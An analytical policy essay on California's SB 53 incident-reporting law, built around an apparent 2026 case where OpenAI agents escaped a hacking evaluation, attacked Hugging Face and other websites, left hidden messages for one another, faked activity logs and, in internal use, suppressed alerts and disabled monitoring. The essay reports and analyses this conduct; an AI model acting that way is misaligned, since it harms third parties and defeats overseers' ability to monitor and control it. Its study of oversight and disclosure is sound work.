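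OpenAI's disclosure in July is weak evidence of openness. Hugging Face had already published its account and was looking for the attacker, so OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent. The disclosure about the SEC and Census Bureau websites is better evidence, because it followed OpenAI's own review of its models' behavior. But by then California had opened an investigation and other incidents had become known.

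An absence of disclosures provides even less information about the other developers. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had revealed no similar events, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. Meta had disclosed one by September, though the event may have happened after KQED's article. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell which of the companies that disclosed nothing have nothing to report.

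### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which must fit one of four categories.

The attack doesn't fit the category for unauthorized access to model weights, because that category requires death or bodily injury and the attack caused neither. The known accounts also describe agents breaking into another company's systems, not anyone stealing or altering a model's weights.

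It is slightly easier to argue that the attack counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the attack did harm Hugging Face. But the risk has to be one of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Even if the category covers attacks that could have done such harm but didn't, California would have to show that this one could have.

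The event comes closest to the "loss of control" category. OpenAI had told its models to hack within a test, and they left the test and attacked a real company. The event still doesn't qualify, because it caused no injury. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to file a report.

The remaining category is deception, the only one that requires no harm. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether it met the conditions for this category and found the answer "far from clear" in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI.

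One condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, it was unclear to Arnold and Llerena whether this had happened. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, METR published an independent report on the attack. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs goes beyond solving a task in an unexpected way, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

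The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion is closer to the text. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. If every test of hacking ability counted as a test of deception, a developer could exempt almost any escape from the law by pointing to the test in which it began.

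The last condition is that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone can't satisfy the condition.

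California could cite OpenAI's own description of the attack. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). That description will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk. But "dangerous" covers much more than "catastrophic" as SB 53 defines it, so the description alone doesn't show that catastrophic risk materially increased.

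State officials were more certain. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this attack was unusual because the developer's own escaped agents carried it out.

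Snow also spoke before METR published its evidence about the logs. His conclusion may still be right, since the catastrophic-risk condition alone could defeat the claim. But it is an official's opinion, and no court has interpreted the definition. For now, it gives other developers a reason not to report similar incidents. If the state's emergency office thinks that hundreds of agents attacking another company falls below the threshold, a developer whose agent only probes a stranger's website can reasonably assume it has nothing to file.

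If the attack was reportable, OpenAI would also have had to decide when the deadline started. Fifteen days from July 20 would have been August 4, six days before the hearing. California might argue for an earlier date, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. OpenAI could reply that irregular activity isn't an incident, and that it couldn't have discovered a July attack in May.

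The public can't check any of this from state records, because incident reports are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that files nothing about an escaped agent may not have broken any rule. Cruise, by contrast, paid penalties for leaving the worst part of a crash out of a report that the law clearly required.

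### What would a report have told the state?

A report on the Hugging Face attack would probably not have added much to what OpenAI published. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Officials would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen similar behavior before. An engineer would need those details to judge whether the attack revealed a new danger in the models or an ordinary mistake in OpenAI's security.

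The narrow trigger matters more for incidents that outsiders haven't noticed. Even a report with only a date and a short summary would let the state know that something had happened and ask questions.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues instead that SB 1047 would have let the state start building a system of mandatory audits. Audits would probably have helped more than a wider reporting duty, because OpenAI couldn't report an attack it hadn't noticed, while an auditor might have found the weaknesses in its monitoring beforehand. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

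### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, access to investigate the attack. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI let them publish these findings even though they reflected badly on the company, which suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

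OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff did. Calvin said it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

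OpenAI negotiated this partial disclosure with researchers instead of with a legislature or an agency. The researchers could have refused the conditions, but then there might have been no independent report. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have had a stronger position.

The chosen dates left out May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity and its agents hijacked the German website. The choice could also be innocent, since researchers who want to understand an attack in mid-July have good reason to concentrate on the weeks around it. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking before Reuters reported it in September, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover it either. The owner of a hijacked website can see that something is wrong but may be unable to tell that an AI developer's agents are responsible, so a developer can keep such an incident quiet for longer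 than an attack on a company with its own security team.

OpenAI later reported, in early October, that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This behavior fits SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. Because the agents were in internal use, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the behavior was part of an evaluation. If the agents actually hid their activity from their monitors, the main remaining dispute would be whether the incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have sent the state a confidential report about the incident, but outsiders would have no way to know.

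### OpenAI's own framework and its call for a stricter law

After the attack, OpenAI also created a framework that Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, described to the Associated Press as a way to identify when its agents' actions don't match the company's instructions or goals.

A test of that kind covers much more than SB 53's definition, because an agent can depart from its instructions without hurting anyone, deceiving anyone or making a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face attack and the behavior on the German and American government websites would clearly meet it. The test also avoids the problem Arnold and Llerena see in the state laws, where a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report the incident.

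OpenAI can revise its own framework, and outsiders can't easily check whether an incident it excluded should have been included. A voluntary framework also places no duty on competitors that don't adopt one. Arnold and Llerena observe that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, which gives each developer a reason to disclose a little less than the others.

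A stricter law would remove some of that disadvantage, which may help explain why OpenAI changed its position. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the attack its leaders publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53. By then, OpenAI had already suffered much of the disadvantage of being open. If the law required every large developer to report escaped agents, OpenAI's competitors would have to reveal incidents they could otherwise keep private.

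The same reasoning gives competitors grounds for suspicion. OpenAI had just built a process for reviewing its agents' behavior and could adapt it to a new legal duty with little extra work, while a smaller developer would have to build one. How much this would disadvantage smaller developers depends on which companies the duty covers and what it requires. Even a small company could file a short notice of each escape with little work, but a full technical investigation could occupy its security staff for weeks.

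To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the incident, and could report less urgent events periodically. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed, and add events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They would also let an agency refine the list by rule, because officials will learn which incidents are informative only after seeing some.

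By the beginning of October, Newsom had also signed two California bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order that aimed to speed up oversight of AI and called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The bill he vetoed in 2024 would have required a kill switch, among other things.

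### California's subpoena

Attorney General Bonta didn't need SB 53 to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

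A subpoena avoids most of the disputes that arise under SB 53. The state chooses the questions, so the company can't decide that an event falls below a threshold and file nothing. But the state has to know enough about an event to start asking, and in this case it knew because Hugging Face had published what happened.

The company can still dispute how much it must hand over. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. He made the allegation in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit on November 16. If the allegation is accurate, California received mainly information that OpenAI had already given to others, and little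 from the internal records that could show what its staff knew.

Some of the redactions may have been legitimate. For example, messages to an organization that OpenAI's agents had attacked could reveal that organization's weaknesses. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to give the likely plaintiff no more than it must. But California isn't the only state to complain. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reported in September that an Alabama official had accused OpenAI of not supplying everything her state's subpoena sought.

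OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were losses of control reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's later description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" blurs that distinction. Some of the incidents could be as serious as the Hugging Face attack, while others might involve an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which are which without a description of each, and the state says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

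An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the lawsuit, adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. That would be about a third of the total, though the two counts may not use the same definition of an incident.

SB 53's loss-of-control category requires an injury, so a developer can lose control of its agents more than 80 times without anyone being hurt, acknowledge this to the state attorney general, and not have to report any of those cases under that category.

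### The lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisances are harms that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people.

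California Attorney General Bonta's case under the Unfair Competition Law rests partly on OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Bonta also claims that unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

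The complaint also faults OpenAI for removing safeguards while it tests and trains models. But a developer that wants to measure how well a model can hack has to remove the filters that make it refuse, because refusals would hide that ability. The state has a better argument about the environment in which OpenAI ran those tests, since a model without its usual safeguards needs stronger containment and closer supervision.

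Under general consumer law, California doesn't have to prove that an incident met any of SB 53's four definitions, only that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or its statements deceptive, or that its testing was a nuisance. This approach also gives some legal force to a company's voluntary promises, including any in its new framework. But if courts penalize companies for broken safety promises, cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less.

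The civil penalties look small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court could count far more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately. California is also seeking an order changing how OpenAI tests its models and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost the company much more than the penalties.

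OpenAI told the Associated Press that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Pusateri pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

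The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's claim that the problem extends beyond one company. They don't address the allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and withheld information from investigators. OpenAI's published reports partly address the allegation of withholding, because they contain far more detail than SB 53 would have required. But Bonta is asking about all the incidents, and the independent report covers only 18 days.

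No court has tested any of the allegations. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal records and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and a judge will decide any dispute over what the company may withhold.

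## How do frontier AI developers differ from other regulated companies?

Frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks and run most of the tests on their models. There are very few of these developers, and some ask for stricter rules. They hold details that could help an attacker. California's maximum fine is very small compared with a large developer's revenue. These features could make disclosure duties work differently in AI than in chemicals, tobacco or cars, but only if companies in those industries didn't share them.

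Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described several of these difficulties in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, before any US state had passed a frontier AI law. They proposed that developers report the details of their models' design and training only to governments, but share test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Reports would also cover near misses, most of which SB 53 excludes by requiring an injury. The proposal came partly from inside a developer, since Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked.

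### Do developers write their own rules?

SB 53 binds a large developer to its own framework, so a dispute can depend on the company's wording instead of the legislature's, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Trust but Verify* gives a reason for this design. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting may expose people to serious risks. If developers choose their methods and publish the evidence, legislators can learn from it before they write stricter rules.

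US chemical plants are a close parallel. Under federal accident-prevention rules, plants develop many of their own safety procedures, and most must audit their compliance every three years, usually with an auditor of their choice. EPA (2026), a proposal to loosen these rules, acknowledges that some plants' audits are inadequate. A 2024 rule required an outside auditor after one reportable accident. EPA now proposes either to drop that requirement or to limit it, for a ten-year trial period, to plants with two accidents in five years.

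EPA's main reason is that it lacks data showing that outside audits improve compliance with its program. It also can't predict which plants will have a second accident. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 did not have another within ten years. California could also lack data if it lets developers choose their own methods for years without collecting comparable results.

EPA specifies what a plant's prevention program must contain, whereas SB 53 lists topics and lets the developer decide what to promise on each. This difference is a matter of degree, and it doesn't affect every dispute. For example, the disagreement over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack was about the statute's definition of an incident, which developers can't change.

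### Will developers test less if they must report the results?

An unreleased AI model's capabilities may be unknown until someone tests it, and the developer decides who gets access. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Companies have long argued that penalizing them for violations found in their own environmental audits discourages them from looking. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. It would never have known about the violations without the company's review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of why companies look for too few problems.

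Suppose a plant has a hidden leak that will cause $1 million of damage. Finding it would cost the owner $100,000 and fixing it another $600,000, so society gains $300,000 if the owner does both. Because an investigation leaves records, the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the leak if the owner has investigated and a 25% chance if not. The regulator sets the fine at $2 million so that an owner who knows about the leak and does nothing expects to pay $1 million, the full cost of the damage.

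The owner still does better by not looking, because finding and fixing the leak costs $700,000 and the expected fine for not looking is only $500,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. If that fine were $4 million, not looking would cost the owner $1 million on average, so investigating would be cheaper. Because a regulator often can't see how hard a company looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on how the regulator found the violation, whether the company disclosed it, or what the company did to correct it.

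Evidence from actual plants gives this fear less support. By 1997 more than 20 states had passed laws that kept audit findings confidential, known as audit privilege, or waived penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed, known as immunity. If fear of penalties was preventing audits, plants in those states should have audited more. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results of a survey of 988 manufacturing plants:

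| State's approach | Plants that audited themselves | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege or immunity law | 78% | 28% |
| Policy of leniency, but no law | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing were not statistically significant. About 90% of plants said a very important reason for auditing was to find and correct violations before an inspector found them. Separately, the EPA wrote to 22 steel mills, offering lower penalties for violations they disclosed and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations.

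Stoner and Miller were EPA officials, and EPA had opposed the state laws for ten years. EPA also paid for the survey, though it didn't design the questions. Only 41% of the plants approached took part, and plants with good audit programs may have been more willing to answer.

*Self-Policing in Environmental Regulation* finds that air pollution rose under immunity laws, which waive penalties, and fell under privilege laws, which keep a company's findings confidential. If the laws caused these changes, regulators should be more willing to offer confidentiality than to waive penalties. But states that passed one kind of law may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution.

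The survey is less reassuring for AI. The plants audited themselves partly because they feared inspections, and SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections of models. But developers have other reasons to test, since they need to know what a model can do before they sell it and must run any test they promise in their frameworks.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to assess a risk poorly, or not at all, if it must report only when it does an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one. They recommend minimum requirements for these assessments. They also expect that the gap between developers' internal and public models may grow, which would make outsiders more dependent on tests that only the developer can run.

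Chemical companies already have a similar incentive, since section 8(e) makes them report worrying studies but doesn't make them run any.

### Could the details help attackers?

A developer that publishes exactly how its safeguards fail may show criminals how to get past them. Kolt and colleagues add that criminals could intercept even a confidential report. The longest US argument over a similar danger concerns accidents at chemical plants.

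The Clean Air Act requires plants with large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to estimate the consequences of a worst-case release, including how far it would spread and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s, more than 15,000 plants had to include these scenarios in a risk management plan, and EPA designed an electronic form so that it could post the plans online. The FBI and other agencies objected that people anywhere in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but anyone could still request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act.

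In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for a year, and indefinitely if the government issued new rules by then. State and local officials kept access for emergency planning, and qualified researchers could see the data if they didn't pass it on. Any plant could publish its own scenarios. Most had to hold a public meeting about their plans, though small businesses could post a summary instead.

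The new rules came a year later, in the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), and directed the public to federal reading rooms. The draft called for at least 50 rooms, where visitors could take notes on up to ten plants a month but not make copies. EPA's 2026 proposal gives the limit as ten plants a year.

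The two agencies had first assessed the risks and benefits of disclosure. They concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack, but that public access would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. They based the expected benefits partly on experience with the Toxics Release Inventory, where the plants that news reports had called the worst polluters cut their emissions more than others did. They had too little data to estimate how many deaths disclosing or withholding the scenarios would cause or prevent.

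The security claim was reasonable for a searchable national database of scenarios, which would have let an attacker compare thousands of targets in minutes. Critics replied that a skilled person could calculate similar scenarios from public information, but this took considerable effort. No attacker had caused a chemical release in the United States, though police had stopped two recent plots.

The reading rooms offered limited protection. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Issues Worst Case Scenario Regulations*, a critical statement from an advocacy group, staff had to look at each visitor's identification but didn't have to record it. Visitors could also post their notes online.

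The claim became weaker when companies applied it to other information. In 2024 EPA opened a website covering nearly 12,000 plants. It included facts such as each plant's chemicals and past accidents, but not the scenarios. EPA took the site down in April 2025. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked it to, citing security, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

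In February 2026 EPA proposed a reduced version of the site that would have no map and allow searches only by county or plant name. The agency acknowledged that it knew of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to more crime, and it cited research that found no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This record offers little support for hiding information other than the scenarios. It doesn't show that the scenarios themselves would be safe to publish, because the government has restricted them for much of that time.

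In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, a comment for an environmental data group, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object that EPA still relies on a Justice Department report from 2000. They also note that when a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026, neighbors could no longer read its plan online.

AI developers could separate dangerous details from useful ones in the same way. Publishing a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent would help an attacker. Reporting that the model's safeguards failed in 12 of 200 tests would help an attacker much less and would give the public important information.

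Secrecy may matter more for AI than for chemical plants in one respect, because someone can misuse a public model from anywhere but must usually get close to a plant to attack it. But a developer can often fix a weakness and then publish the details, while a plant can't easily move away from its neighbors.

### Can a report about so few companies be anonymous?

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized and aggregated information about AI incidents. Readers may still be able to tell who was involved, because SB 53's main duties apply to very few companies.

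Congress tried something similar with chemical plants. During the first year of the 1999 Act, the public could see accident scenarios only in a form that hid each plant's identity and location, which could work because there were thousands of plants. According to the Justice Department report that Chernila and Pacenza criticize, over 7,000 worst-case toxic scenarios had more than 1,000 people living within reach of the release, so a summary that gave only the type of accident and that population threshold could describe any of them.

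When only a few companies file reports, a published total can reveal how many each one filed. Suppose two developers file seven incident reports between them and the state publishes only the total. A developer that filed two knows that the other filed five. The public can't work this out from the total alone, but if one developer announced that it had filed none, everyone would know that the other had filed all seven.

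Descriptions of incidents are even harder to disguise. If a summary mentioned agents that had attacked a platform for AI models in July 2026, most readers would think of OpenAI. Kolt and colleagues similarly note that the tests described in a report can reveal which developer ran them. They recommend anonymity mainly for reports that go to other developers and outside experts, and would let government agencies with good security see the names. People also move between the organizations involved, so former colleagues may recognize an incident from a few details. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's emergency office.

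Arnold and Llerena still favor letting companies anonymize and aggregate reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding a problem. Whether this works depends on what is reported. A combined list of ingredients, like the cigarette makers', can hide which company submitted each one even when there are only a few companies, but an account of an unusual attack usually reveals which company it came from.

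Keeping companies anonymous may also become easier. *Trust but Verify* predicts that AI incidents will become more frequent, and larger totals would reveal less about any one company. A disclosure law doesn't have to offer anonymity, though. NHTSA publishes crash reports under the companies' names, even though only a handful of companies operate robotaxis. California hasn't yet published a summary, so there is no evidence on whether readers can identify the developers in one.

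### Why do some developers ask for regulation?

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

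Some companies in other industries have also supported disclosure. Baker Hughes proposed a format for disclosing fracking chemicals, and some industry trade associations supported EPA's 2024 rules on giving the public information about chemical plants, while others opposed them. Companies in the same industry often want different rules, and a company may change its position when its circumstances change.

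OpenAI may have been sincerely worried. Its own agents had just attacked another company, and it had paused some work on its Astra model until it could introduce stronger controls. It was also asking for rules that would burden itself, since it said that better security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it had already incurred some of that cost and delay, and it made the request when it needed to reassure regulators and investors, so the timing doesn't show whether the worry was sincere.

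It may also have wanted to raise rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would need more safety staff and monitoring technology. His company specializes in AI control systems, so he may know these costs well but could also gain from rules that increase demand for such products. OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

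But unless California lowered SB 53's revenue threshold, stricter versions of the law's main duties would apply to OpenAI's large competitors and not to start-ups. Kimura also thinks the requirements may be both a barrier to competitors and a necessary protection.

OpenAI favored federal oversight both in its objections to SB 1047 and in its 2025 requests on SB 53. A wish for one federal rule explains those positions better than its latest one, which asks California for a tougher rule. A company that wanted only a federal rule would have little reason to ask for that, unless it hoped that Congress would copy California's law or replace it.

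The state could learn how OpenAI behaves once it has to report by comparing its filings with what investigators later find. A regulator can't predict that behavior from any of these motives.

### Are the penalties too small to matter?

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 13 minutes. One with $70 billion earns it in seven and a half. For a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, the same penalty equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue. Two other regimes allow much larger penalties:

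| Maximum penalty | Revenue time at $40 billion a year | Revenue time at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| NHTSA crash reporting: about $139 million for a related series of violations | 30 hours | 17 hours |
| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

Only the European penalty increases with the size of the company. The comparison somewhat understates SB 53's penalties, because California could allege several violations at once, while NHTSA's figure already covers a whole series of violations.

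However, low penalties for withholding information also exist outside AI. EPA's 1991 audit program capped each chemical company's penalties at $1 million, and the 1999 Act capped penalties for leaking accident scenarios at $1 million a year for each person or organization.

A high maximum penalty may also matter little in practice. NHTSA's penalty for Cruise was about 1% of the agency's current maximum, and by spring 2026 the FDA had not fined anyone for failing to report trial results.

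Regulators and courts can also put pressure on a company by restricting its business. Cruise probably lost more from the suspension of its permits than from fines, and a court order that delayed a model's release could cost a developer more than any fine under SB 53.

Kolt and colleagues suggest another way to put pressure on developers in a voluntary reporting system. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A deposit that rose with revenue would matter to large companies as well as small ones.

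### How strong is the evidence for each difference?

The table rates each feature of AI by how much it distinguishes AI developers from companies in the other industries, not by whether the feature is real.

| Claimed difference | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write the commitments that bind them | Well supported | Chemical plants write many of their own procedures, but EPA specifies what their programs must contain |
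| A duty to report discourages testing | Plausible | Plants audited themselves with or without legal protection, but they also faced inspectors |
| Details could help attackers | Plausible | Chemical plants raised the same concern, but people can misuse a public AI model from anywhere |
| Anonymous summaries identify companies | Plausible | The subtraction is simple with so few developers, but California hasn't published a summary yet |
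| Developers ask for regulation | Weak | Some companies in other industries did too, and OpenAI's motives are unclear |
| Penalties are too small to matter | Weak | The sums are tiny beside revenue, but other industries have also paid little for withholding information |
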